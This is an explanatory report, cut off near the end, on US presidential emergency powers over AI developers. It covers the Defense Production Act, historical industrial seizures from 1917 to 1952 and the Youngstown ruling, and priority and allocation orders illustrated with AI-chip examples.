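# Emergency powers to compel or take over AI developers

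## What it means to compel or take over an AI developer

Congress has given the US president powers over private companies for use in defense, emergencies and war. Depending on the power, officials can demand information from a firm, put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders, restrict what the firm sells, or take over its plants. Since 2023, one Democratic and one Republican administration have used or threatened to use such powers on AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

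Compelling a developer means ordering it, under threat of legal penalty, to report, supply or change something while its owners keep control. In a seizure, which lawyers also call taking possession, the government takes over the company's property or operations, temporarily or permanently. Nationalization means lasting government ownership of a company or a whole industry.

### The steps of intervention

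The steps a government can take range roughly from mild to severe. The term "weights" refers to the numbers that training produces and that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

| Step | What it would mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Demanding information | The company must tell officials what it is training, how its safety tests came out and what weights it holds, and otherwise carries on as before. |
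| Jumping the queue | The government gets the same model as every other customer, but gets it first. |
| Dictating terms of supply | The company must sell on conditions that officials choose, for example without its own ban on certain uses. |
| Blocking a release | The company has a finished model and cannot offer it, to foreigners or to anyone, until an official agrees. |
| Taking possession | Officials, or managers they appoint, decide what the data centers run and who may use the model, while the shareholders keep their shares. |
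| Owning the company | The government holds shares and, with enough of them, picks the board and so the chief executive. |

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and support private industry for national defense, can authorize all of the first three steps. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein analyzes how the act would apply to an AI developer. The Biden administration had already used its information-gathering powers to make developers report on their training runs and test results. The government also regularly uses the act to jump the queue when it buys software and IT services. At an AI developer, it would jump the queue for the application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to the model.

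Whether the government can dictate terms is less settled, partly because this covers two different demands. The government might want the same model, with the same weights, but without the usage rules in the developer's contract. Or it might want the developer to retrain the model so that it stops declining certain requests. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and it is an open question whether the DPA lets a president order a company to make something it does not already make. The two demands also differ in practice. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, who draws on a few years of technical work at a leading lab, imagines a dispute in which the military wins the contract terms it wanted but finds that the newest model still refuses some of its requests. Those refusals come from training, so changing the contract does not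 remove them.

At the fourth step the government's aim reverses, and it wants less of the product in circulation. The usual tool is export control, which requires a company to get permission before giving foreign persons access to a technology. The AI safety group Redwood Research points out, in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, that the executive can change export controls without a vote of Congress, whereas expropriation or nationalization would need one. A president can therefore take some quite damaging steps alone, so the table's order of severity only partly matches the order of legal difficulty.

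Ownership is the hardest to place in this order, because a government can own any share of a company. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) counts thirty deals since January 2025 in which the US government announced direct ownership investments. They total $26.7 billion and include 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake in itself (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill for a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies (The Daily Signal, *America, the Hedge Fund*, 2026). *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) goes furthest, proposing that both companies become government agencies. Each would be split into a product arm, which public managers would run somewhat like a national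 laboratory, and a separate arm for operating the computers.

A government that owns 5 percent of a developer's shares has far less say over a model than one that owns none but has a valid order dictating the terms of supply. This is one reason people arguing about "nationalizing AI" often mean different things. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes nationalizing AI, counts equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships as "soft" nationalization and outright ownership as "hard" nationalization. A writer at Tech Policy Press also includes subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts, and concludes that by this definition the nationalization of AI has already begun. A term that covers both subsidies and confiscation is of little use for determining what a particular law allows, though it may describe the trend fairly.

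A government can also get results from a power it never uses. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, as saying that merely having an authority available can be enough leverage. The main example so far is the Pentagon's threat to use the DPA against Anthropic in February 2026.

### What there is to take

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act (DPA) with steel mills and tank factories in mind, and the comparison with AI is reasonable. A leading developer depends on land, buildings, grid connections, gas turbines and chips, and it turns large amounts of data, its raw material, into something the rest of the economy uses. jhallard, who doubts that coercion would work, accepts these similarities. But while a government that seizes a steel mill gets steel, what it would get from an AI developer depends on which parts of the company it can keep.

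Weights are the easiest part to acquire. A mill stands in one place, and taking it means taking it away from somebody. Weights are files. A government could copy them and leave the original where it was, and the developer could go on serving its customers the same afternoon. With the copy and enough chips, officials could run the model without any further help from the people who made it. (The same property makes weights attractive to thieves, who would not need the developer's help either.)

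The copy does not include the developer's next model. jhallard calls this kind of access "a depreciating asset", and guesses that a model obtained under compulsion would lose its lead within a quarter and might trail the competition within a year. Those figures come from a thought experiment, so they are tentative. How much the loss matters depends on the use. Armed forces often prefer a reliable, well-tested system to a new one, but in cyberwarfare a small advantage in capability may matter a lot.

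Compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run models, is physical property like a mill, but it often belongs to someone other than the developer. According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 mostly use capacity that they rent from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic and Google through its own AI lab, rents data-center capacity to both.

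An order addressed to Anthropic alone would therefore not give the government the machines that run Anthropic's models. The government would also have to deal with the cloud companies, which have other customers. Google DeepMind differs because its parent owns the chips, although Google rents many of them out. These arrangements are also changing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026.

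For a government that needs to act quickly, existing data centers are more useful than the power to redirect chip orders. jhallard estimates that new orders take months or years to produce results, while repurposing a working data center might take weeks if the recipient knows how to use it.

A government that controls an AI developer's board can replace the chief executive, but it cannot make researchers stay, work hard, or volunteer an idea that would fix a training run. By jhallard's account, there is no written recipe for a leading model. Training runs succeed or fail for reasons that nobody fully understands, and much of the relevant knowledge lies in what particular researchers know and how their teams work. Steel mills also need skilled workers, who can resign, but an AI developer depends on fewer people, and they can leave more easily. California does not enforce non-compete agreements,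 so researchers move between labs at will, and many senior ones are rich enough that pay is not what keeps them.

The best real-world evidence for this is Meta's experience. It hired top researchers from rival labs with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but as of early 2026 it had still not regained its place among the leaders. One case proves little, and Meta recruited individuals, whereas a seizure would at first keep whole teams together. Still, it suggests know-how does not transfer easily even when the researchers are willing.

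Staff have more freedom than their employer because an individual can quit quietly, while a company trying to leave the country would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of people and move large physical and financial assets. Redwood Research thinks a company could not do this in secret. The government also has some leverage over individuals, because many researchers are in the country on visas.

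jhallard also raises a serious objection to this whole line of reasoning. The labs are trying to automate their own research. If they succeed, the number of people whose departure would hurt them shrinks, and power inside the company moves up to its executives, whom governments know how to pressure. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. A lab in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research looks more like an ordinary defense contractor. Nobody knows how quickly the one turns into the other, so a takeover that would wreck a developer today might work tolerably well in a few years.

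Finally, a developer depends on its customers. Their payments help it raise money for the next round of chips, and their use of the product yields data for training the next model. Customers can leave if they expect political trouble or a slower product, so a government that took over a developer could end up with a shrinking business. But it would also gain control over who can use the developer's models, which is valuable in itself. For example, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly wrote software with Anthropic's Claude through a coding tool until Anthropic cut them off.

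### Powers that need an emergency and powers that do not

*National Emergency Powers* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) distinguishes powers that are always available to the president from standby powers, which stay dormant until the president formally declares a national emergency. The Defense Production Act (DPA) belongs to the first group, so the president doesn't need to declare an emergency to issue a priority order, which a supplier must fill before its other customers' orders.

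Congress attaches an end date to most of the act's standing powers. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives that date as September 30, 2026. President Trump still invoked the act in late October to raise oil production, as Jeyaretnam reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026).

To use standby powers under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must declare an emergency and specify which statutory powers the declaration will activate. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) counts 137 statutory provisions, including powers to shut down or take over communications facilities and to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval.

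The act sets no demanding test for what counts as an emergency. Goitein, who directs national security work at the Brennan Center and is a strong critic of Trump's use of these powers, counts nine declarations in the first eight months of Trump's second term, compared with eleven in Biden's four years. She says Biden also stretched an emergency power when he tried to cancel student debt in 2022, a plan the Supreme Court later blocked. In practice, a president may therefore need only to sign a declaration to move from peacetime to emergency powers.

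A president who declares an emergency gains only the powers that Congress has written into law, not a general authority to do whatever the situation seems to require, and some of those powers need more than a declaration. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law behind most US sanctions, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions and freeze assets. Goitein explains that the law permits seizure only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has come under foreign attack, and only of a foreign enemy's property. It would not let a president confiscate an American-owned AI developer. A freeze could still do great harm, and Redwood Research thinks it would probably cripple a developer that tried to move abroad.

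### Two fears

A disagreement about who is more dangerous underlies the legal questions. One fear is that a few companies, or the people who run them, will hold power that no public body can check. Sanders says that a public stake would "block oligarch decisions that harm the American people". In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of oligarchs.

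The other fear is executive concentration, in which a president holds power that legislatures and courts cannot check and also controls the most capable AI systems. People on both sides of US politics voice this fear. Goitein calls emergency rule a hallmark of authoritarian regimes. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, warned in June 2026 that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style social control. Fortune (2026) reported that hours later Trump in effect endorsed the idea of public stakes in AI companies.

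## Presidential seizures of industry, 1917 to 1952

From the First World War to the Korean War, US presidents fairly often took over private businesses, including railroads, coal mines, aircraft plants and a mail-order retailer. They usually did so because a labor dispute threatened production, and most owners had their property back within a year. Lawyers arguing today about whether a president could take over an AI developer draw much of their law from this period, especially from Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the 1952 Supreme Court case that ended it.

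That case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1952. It also contains a good record of earlier presidential seizures, because Justice Felix Frankfurter attached a table of them going back to the Civil War.

### The railroads and the telegraph

President Woodrow Wilson took possession of the railroads on December 28, 1917, almost nine months after the United States entered the First World War. Labor trouble and congestion had kept them from serving the war effort well. Wilson relied mainly on a 1916 law that let the government take over transportation in wartime. The government raised wages and changed how the railroads operated. An act of Congress ended its possession on March 1, 1920, more than a year after the fighting stopped.

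Congress passed a resolution on July 16, 1918, authorizing the president to take over the telegraph lines, and Wilson did so nine days later. Officials stopped the companies from discriminating against union members and returned the lines after about a year.

The War Department also took individual factories. It took a carpet company's plant in Lowell, Massachusetts, for a cartridge maker to use. It put a government corporation in charge of the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, and it apparently seized a safe manufacturer in Ohio on the same day it issued the order the company was supposed to fill. Frankfurter's opinion lists eleven industrial seizures under Wilson, who acted, or purported to act, under authority from Congress in all of them.

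### From North American Aviation to the coal mines

Franklin Roosevelt's first seizure had less legal support. On June 9, 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War, he seized the North American Aviation plant in Inglewood, California, where workers had been on strike for four days. His order cited no statute, only the company's defense contracts and the government-owned machinery, materials and unfinished work in the plant. The strike ended the next day. Roosevelt returned the plant on July 2, after the company and the union agreed on a wage increase and on "maintenance of membership", which required union members to stay in the union for the length of the contract. Robert Jackson, who was attorney general at the time and later sat on the Supreme Court, wrote that the owners had virtually consented.

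Roosevelt seized the coal mines on May 2, 1943, again without citing a statute. The seizure ended a ten-day strike, but miners struck twice more in June while the government held the mines. The secretary of the interior lengthened the working week to six eight-hour days, which raised the miners' take-home pay.

On June 25, a few days after the second of those June strikes began, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, usually called the Smith-Connally Act. It let the president take immediate possession of plants, mines and other facilities equipped to produce things useful to the war. The government returned the coal mines in October and seized them again on November 1, this time under the new act. Harry Truman took the soft-coal mines again in 1946 and held them for over a year. During that time the secretary of the interior signed a contract with the miners' union that provided higher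 pay, a welfare and retirement fund, and safety rules. The owners had to accept most of those terms when they got the mines back.

Seizures did not always benefit workers. In August 1944, Philadelphia transit employees struck to protest a federal ruling against segregation, and the government took over the transit company until the strike ended. The same month, in a dispute over overtime at San Francisco machine shops, officials canceled employees' draft deferments, gasoline rations and job-referral rights.

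### How the Montgomery Ward seizure worked

Montgomery Ward was a mail-order company with 600 stores and 78,000 employees. According to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020), its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and the New Deal. In 1943 Avery refused to renew the contract with the union at the company's Chicago warehouse, and he refused to obey the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that mediated wartime labor disputes. The union struck on April 12, 1944. On April 25 Roosevelt ordered the secretary of commerce to seize the company's Chicago facilities and operate them in whatever way the war required.

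It was unclear whether the Smith-Connally Act applied to Montgomery Ward, a retailer. The act covered facilities for manufacture, production or mining, and the company's lawyers said that its main business was none of these and had nothing to do with the war. Attorney General Francis Biddle replied that one division made aircraft parts and that farmers depended on the company's deliveries. He added that Montgomery Ward had requested and received tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce goods on the ground that it was essential to the war. (An AI developer that describes its models as vital to national security might give a future attorney general much the same argument.) Biddle also argued, independently of the act, that the president's combined constitutional powers in wartime include taking reasonable steps to prevent labor disturbances that seriously threaten the war effort.

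On April 26 the under secretary of commerce, Wayne Taylor, went to Avery's office with a Justice Department lawyer. A US marshal, eight deputies and almost four dozen soldiers joined them later. Avery refused to comply, and the next day Biddle had soldiers carry him out of the building.

The Commerce Department was now formally in charge of the business, but Avery could still manage most of it by telephone. Little changed for the workers either, since the government extended their expired contract until they could vote on which union, if any, should represent them.

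Americans had broadly tolerated wartime takeovers, as the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* notes, but about 60 percent of respondents to a Gallup poll thought this one was a mistake. The House set up a committee to investigate. On May 9, two weeks after Roosevelt's order, the government returned the company to its chairman, who had made no concessions.

In December workers struck at Montgomery Ward's Detroit facilities, and the government seized the company's operations in nine cities. This time it imposed maintenance of membership and deducted union dues from the pay of workers who agreed. It also asked a court to declare the seizure lawful. The company answered that the War Labor Board's orders were only advisory and that the president could not lawfully enforce them by seizing property, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *United States v. Montgomery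 Ward & Co.* (1945).

The trial judge agreed with the company on both the statute and the Constitution. A divided appeals court reversed, reasoning that "production" included handling and transporting goods. After the war ended, the government returned the property at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945, the night before it filed its response in the Supreme Court, and the justices ordered the case dismissed because there was nothing left to decide. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on Biddle's constitutional claim, and Truman could still use it later.

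### How many seizures rested on a statute

John Blackman studied 71 presidential seizures in labor disputes, starting with Abraham Lincoln's seizure of a Pennsylvania railroad in 1864. The count of 71 appears in Ragan (1968), *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes by John L. Blackmun* [sic], a review of Blackman's book.

Frankfurter's table, which is more useful on the legal basis, lists 68 seizures between 1941 and 1946, 60 of which arose from labor disputes. The president's order cites a particular statute in 55 cases. The other 13 orders cite only the Constitution and laws in general, sometimes along with the government's contracts with the company. Eleven of those 13 came before Congress passed the Smith-Connally Act. After that, presidents nearly always cited a statute. One of the two exceptions is the first Montgomery Ward order, though Biddle had defended it partly under that act.

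These figures show what presidents cited, which is a weaker thing than what a court would have accepted. Few companies challenged a seizure's validity.

Only eight of the seizures arose from something other than a labor dispute, but these are perhaps closer to what people imagine for AI. In 1944 the Navy took over a Pennsylvania manufacturer that would not deliver at the prices the Navy had fixed. In April 1942 the government installed a new board and new officers at Brewster Aeronautical, an aircraft maker that had fallen behind on deliveries. The government left a month later, but by then the majority shareholders had put their votes into a trust that favored the new president for two and a half years. Of the cases in the table, Brewster looks most like an attempt to replace a company's management without changing its ownership.

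### Truman takes the steel mills

By 1952 the Smith-Connally Act was no longer in force. Congress had passed the Taft-Hartley Act over Truman's veto in 1947 to deal with national strikes. While debating it, the House voted more than three to one against an amendment that would have let the president seize plants.

The United States was fighting in Korea without a declaration of war, but under a national emergency that Truman had proclaimed in December 1950. The steelworkers' contracts expired at the end of 1951. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, blames the government's wage and price controls for the deadlock that followed. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could only recommend terms, and the union postponed its strike. When the board reported in March 1952, the union accepted its terms and the companies rejected them. The union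 then called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the nation's steel mills. Sawyer told each company's president to stay on as operating manager for the United States. Unless Sawyer decided otherwise, managers went on collecting and spending money in the company's name, and the company could still pay dividends to its shareholders. But Sawyer could now set wages and working conditions, which the two sides had been fighting over. He was to return the mills once he judged that national defense no longer required holding them and that they would keep running.

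Three existing laws offered Truman another route:

- Under Taft-Hartley he could have appointed a board of inquiry and then asked a court to block the strike for up to 80 days. If that failed, he would have had to report to Congress. The government argued that the union's voluntary delay of 99 days had already done more.
- Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, officials could have placed compulsory orders for steel for the armed forces, and then taken any plant that refused or failed to fill them.
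- The DPA at that time included a power, since lapsed, to acquire property for defense. Government lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

Justice Tom Clark was puzzled that the government had ignored the Selective Service Act without explaining why. A government order did not have to cover a plant's whole output, and in 1918 officials had placed such orders and seized the plants within days.

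Truman did report the seizure to Congress the next morning, and he wrote again twelve days later. Congress took no action either way.

### The ruling

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Steel: The Supreme Court stands up to the President* recounts that their lawyers at first cautiously asked the trial judge, David Pine, for a middle course. Pine's surprise at this encouraged them to attack the president's authority directly. The government's lawyer then had to identify the source of that authority, and cited Article II of the Constitution, which deals with the presidency, and any "inherent, implied or residual powers" that followed from it. Waxman and Weitzman report that the government copied most of its discussion of these powers almost verbatim from its earlier Montgomery Ward briefs.

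Pine ruled against the seizure. An appeals court let the government keep the mills while the Supreme Court considered the case. Truman expected to win, and he had some reason to. Korman points out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a primer on the case, that most of the justices were Truman's friends or former political allies. On June 2, 1952, the Court ruled against him 6 to 3.

Justice Hugo Black wrote in the opinion of the Court that a president's power to seize property has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and the government admitted that no statute authorized the seizure. He reasoned that commanding the armed forces does not include taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. The duty to execute the laws did not authorize the seizure either, because Truman's order carried out the president's own policy and set rules for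 it, which is what a legislature does. Black did not think it mattered whether earlier presidents had done the same.

Frankfurter gave more weight to history. He accepted that a long, unbroken practice, known to Congress and never questioned, can help define executive power. Presidents had withdrawn public land from private claims 252 times over 80 years, and the Court had upheld that practice in 1915. But he found only three precedents for a seizure like Truman's, made without a statute or a declared war, and all three fell between June and December 1941.

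Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who dissented with two colleagues, thought the majority had misread what Congress wanted. Since the attack in Korea, Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid, and American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties. Vinson argued that the president had a duty to carry out the programs Congress had funded, and that those programs needed steel. He also observed that two members of the majority, Clark and Jackson, had taken a much broader view of presidential power when they were attorneys general. Jackson replied that his "earlier partisan advocacy" should not bind him as a judge.

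### Jackson's three categories

Jackson agreed with Black's result, but lawyers now rely more on his separate opinion than on Black's. Jackson argued that a president's power varies with what Congress has done about the same subject, and he sorted the possibilities into three groups.

| What Congress has done | How much power the president has | An example from Jackson's notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorized the action, expressly or by implication | The most possible: the president's own powers plus all that Congress can delegate. A challenger faces a heavy burden. | In a case from 1936, the Court upheld Roosevelt's power to ban certain arms sales abroad under a law that Congress had passed. |
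| 2. Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain. In this "zone of twilight" both branches may have authority, and events are likely to matter more than legal theory. | Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court, during the Civil War. Congress later ratified it. |
| 3. Expressed or implied its opposition | The least: only what remains of the president's powers after subtracting those of Congress. | Roosevelt removed a member of the Federal Trade Commission against the policy of Congress, and the Court ruled against him in 1935. |

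Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third group. The government had conceded that no statute authorized it, and Truman had followed none of the laws Congress had passed on when the government could take plants and how to handle national strikes.

The government had also seized the railroads in August 1950 over another labor dispute, under the same 1916 law that Wilson had used, and returned them ten days before the steel ruling. That seizure would presumably belong in the first group, though the president, the war and the kind of dispute were the same as in the steel seizure.

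The government had also argued that a president must have some unwritten power to deal with emergencies. Jackson suspected that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He cited Germany, where the constitution adopted after the First World War let the president suspend individual rights when public order was in danger. Governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend all such rights, which were never restored. British ministers also had sweeping powers in both world wars, but Parliament had granted those powers and could dismiss the ministers. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them. He thought Congress had already shown how to do this by writing emergency powers into statutes in advance. The attorney general had listed 99 such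 powers in 1939.

### What the ruling left open

The government gave back the mills within minutes of the decision, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days. According to The Delaware Gazette, the strike ended after Truman threatened to use the Selective Service Act, which Clark had criticized him for ignoring.

The ruling established that a president cannot seize companies to settle a labor dispute when Congress has provided other methods and declined to authorize seizure. Beyond this, the majority was divided. Only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific authority from a statute or the Constitution, as Louis Fisher notes in the encyclopedia article *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Clark thought the Constitution gives the president extensive power in a grave emergency if Congress has not laid down a procedure. Seven of the nine justices, including the dissenters, left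 some room for a president to act alone when Congress has been silent.

Some justices in *Youngstown* also left particular situations undecided. Justice Harold Burton said the case did not involve an imminent invasion or a threatened attack. Frankfurter declined to say what he would think of a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. The government had not claimed the powers of a declared war, so the Court had no need to define them. Ten years later, Biddle still defended his Montgomery Ward opinion and doubted that *Youngstown* had discredited it.

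These limits did not apply to Congress. Black wrote that its power to authorize such a seizure was "beyond question", and Douglas added that it could approve one after the fact. The Constitution would still require the government to pay for what it took. Frankfurter counted at least 16 laws since 1916 in which Congress had allowed seizure, always with restrictions, such as a time limit or a requirement that the owner had first refused an order. Some laws of this kind are still in force, and a president who relies on one starts in Jackson's first category, where courts are least likely to interfere.

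Truman had told Congress about the seizure twice and received no answer. Jackson did not expect the Court to protect Congress from its own inaction, and warned that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

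## How the Defense Production Act works

A president who issues an order that the Defense Production Act (DPA) authorizes starts in Jackson's first category. The policy journal American Affairs traces the act to the Economic Stabilization Act of 1949, a bill that predates the Korean War, although people usually describe the DPA as a product of that war. In the journal's account, Truman's aides and Congress reworked the bill after American troops entered the war. This helps explain why the DPA, as enacted in 1950, controlled prices and credit as well as production. Only three of its seven titles are still in effect.

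| Title | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority orders and allocation | In use |
| II | Requisitioning property and, from 1951, condemning it | Lapsed June 30, 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production | In use |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
| V | Settling labor disputes | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
| VI | Controls on consumer and real-estate credit | Lapsed in stages, 1952 and 1953 |
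| VII | Definitions, information gathering and general rules | In use |

Title II came closest to a takeover power. It let the government requisition equipment and other property for defense, and an amendment of July 1951 added the power to condemn property, which means taking it through a court proceeding in return for payment. Truman's lawyers thought condemnation was too slow for the steel crisis. Congress let Title II lapse a year after the *Youngstown* ruling and formally repealed it in 2009. The act still lets presidents give companies orders, but since 1953 it has contained no express power to take their property.

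### What Title I allows

The main section of Title I, 50 U.S.C. 4511, lets the president require a company to perform a defense contract before any other contract. To secure that priority, the president can also require a company to accept the contract, if the president finds the company capable of performing it. The allocation power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities among their users "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense.

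The act defines "national defense" to include not only military activity but also energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, preparing for emergencies, and protecting critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" infrastructure. A separate definition lets the president designate any technology as critical if it is essential to national defense. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, studied the act as a tool for AI policy in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021) and had no doubt that it applies to AI.

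The act's limits on these powers are narrow, but some would matter to an AI developer. Title I does not apply to employment contracts, so officials cannot use it to make a researcher keep working. The act does not permit wage or price controls unless Congress authorizes them by joint resolution. No official below cabinet rank can use Title I to make a company help with chemical or biological weapons.

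Another limit protects the civilian market. The president may not use Title I to control the general distribution of a material among civilian buyers without making two findings:

- The material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense.
- The government cannot meet its defense needs in any other way without disrupting normal civilian distribution so badly that it causes appreciable hardship.

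An ordinary priority order does not need these findings, because it moves one customer ahead of others without controlling the whole market. The limit also may not cover rented computing. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* shows that Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991, yet the limit still mentions only "any material". AI chips are clearly materials, but renting time on them looks more like a service, so a government lawyer could argue that a president can control the rental market without first finding scarcity.

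### The rules for priority orders

Companies mostly encounter Title I through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, regulations that the Commerce Department administers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), Commerce handles industrial resources, while other departments run similar systems for food, energy, health resources and civil transportation. An AI developer's chips would therefore fall under Commerce and its electricity under the Department of Energy. Commerce lets the Defense Department and a few other agencies place priority orders themselves.

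The rules below are from the Code of Federal Regulations as of May 2025. The government made further changes to the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* rules in July 2026.

A priority order, which the regulations call a rated order, looks much like a normal purchase order, but it must also carry a rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), the signature of an authorized person, and a statement that the supplier has to follow the regulations.

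An order can be rated DO, which puts it ahead of all ordinary orders, or DX, which puts it ahead of both ordinary and DO orders. According to a guide for industry from the defense trade association NDIA, the vast majority of Defense Department contracts are rated DO and very few programs get DX. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense must approve each use of DX. The Commerce Department can also issue a directive that outranks both ratings.

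The rating travels down the supply chain. A company that needs semiconductors to build a navigation system under a DO order has to place its own DO order for the semiconductors, and its supplier has to do the same for whatever it must buy.

A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. An order can shorten this to 12 hours if officials are preparing for an imminent hazard, or to 6 hours if the hazard has already occurred.

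The general rule is that the company must accept. If it cannot deliver by the date in the order, it must refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can meet, but it cannot give its ordinary customers' orders as the reason. Section 700.13 of the regulations also lets a company refuse an order outright in five situations:

- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
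- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is a private firm that makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Accepting would violate another Commerce order or regulation under the act.

All five apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so Commerce, which runs the system, can take them away. The first two became important in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which raised the unsettled question of whether the act can force a company to make a new product.

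### An example with 100,000 chips

Imagine a cloud company with 100,000 AI chips. It has rented out 90,000 of them and has 10,000 free. The Defense Department sends it a DO order for the use of 30,000 chips for six months, starting on June 1.

The company's available chips cover a third of the order, so it has to find another 20,000. If enough leases expire before June 1, it can fill the order by not renewing them, because the regulations require a supplier to rearrange its schedule only if it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date. Otherwise, it must take chips away from ordinary customers who are still using them.

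The regulations rank priority orders against one another but have no rule for which ordinary customers should lose out. An AI developer that rents 50,000 of the chips might lose 20,000 of them or none, and the cloud company apparently decides which. Epoch AI's figures on chip ownership suggest that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI may be more likely to be displaced as customers than to receive an order themselves.

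The result changes if the government already has priority orders with the company.

| Who is renting the 90,000 chips | New order is rated DO | New order is rated DX |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers only | The company takes 20,000 chips from them. | The company takes 20,000 chips from them. |
| Earlier DO orders: 75,000. Ordinary customers: 15,000 | Only 25,000 chips are available. The company must refuse the date and offer the earliest one on which it can supply 30,000. | The company takes all 15,000 chips from the ordinary customers and 5,000 from the earlier DO orders. |
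| Earlier DX orders: 75,000. Ordinary customers: 15,000 | Only 25,000 chips are available. The company must refuse the date and offer a later one. | Only 25,000 chips are available. The company must refuse the date and offer a later one. |

The company cannot object that its other customers came first or would pay more. It can object that the Defense Department is asking for more chips than it needs, or for delivery sooner than necessary, because the regulations forbid both. It can insist on its usual terms of sale, but it may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable orders. It can also ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception, and there is an appeals procedure.

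The company would have difficulty buying 20,000 new chips to serve all its customers. It can use the government's rating to buy what it needs to fill the order, but not to buy equipment for expanding its plant unless an agency specifically authorizes that. New chips for a data center would probably count as expansion.

Now suppose an AI developer owns the 100,000 chips and uses almost all of them to train its own models. If it has not rented any out for two years, it can refuse the order. If it has rented out 15,000 in that time, it must accept orders up to that number, or up to the same share of its capacity if that is greater. A developer that does not rent out its chips therefore has some protection that a cloud company lacks. This protection does not cover its models, because it sells access to them as a service every day.

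### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

Willfully disobeying Title I, or an order under it, is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, but the possibility of prison may matter more to the executive who has to sign the refusal. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, without posting a bond to cover the company's losses if the order turns out to be wrong.

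Section 707 protects a company from liability for damages or penalties that result from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the example, the customers who lost 20,000 chips could not win damages from the cloud company for breaking their leases. The act does not specify who, if anyone, should compensate them.

Baker thinks this protection has a gap. It plainly covers claims for breach of contract, but the section does not mention torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). Baker expects that courts would want a clearer statement from Congress before setting aside state tort law. A company that supplied a model under a priority order might therefore still have to defend itself in court if the model injured someone. Baker sees the risk as greatest for products that are new or that the company does not normally make.

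### Allocation orders

A priority order changes which customers a company serves first. An allocation order lets officials decide what a company does with its capacity, even when no government agency is buying anything. The Code of Federal Regulations describes three types of allocation order.

| Type | What it requires | What it might mean for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Keep capacity in reserve for priority orders that have not arrived yet. | A cloud company keeps 20,000 chips free. |
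| Directive | Take or stop a particular action, such as moving facilities from one purpose to another. | A developer stops training one model and uses the data center for something else. |
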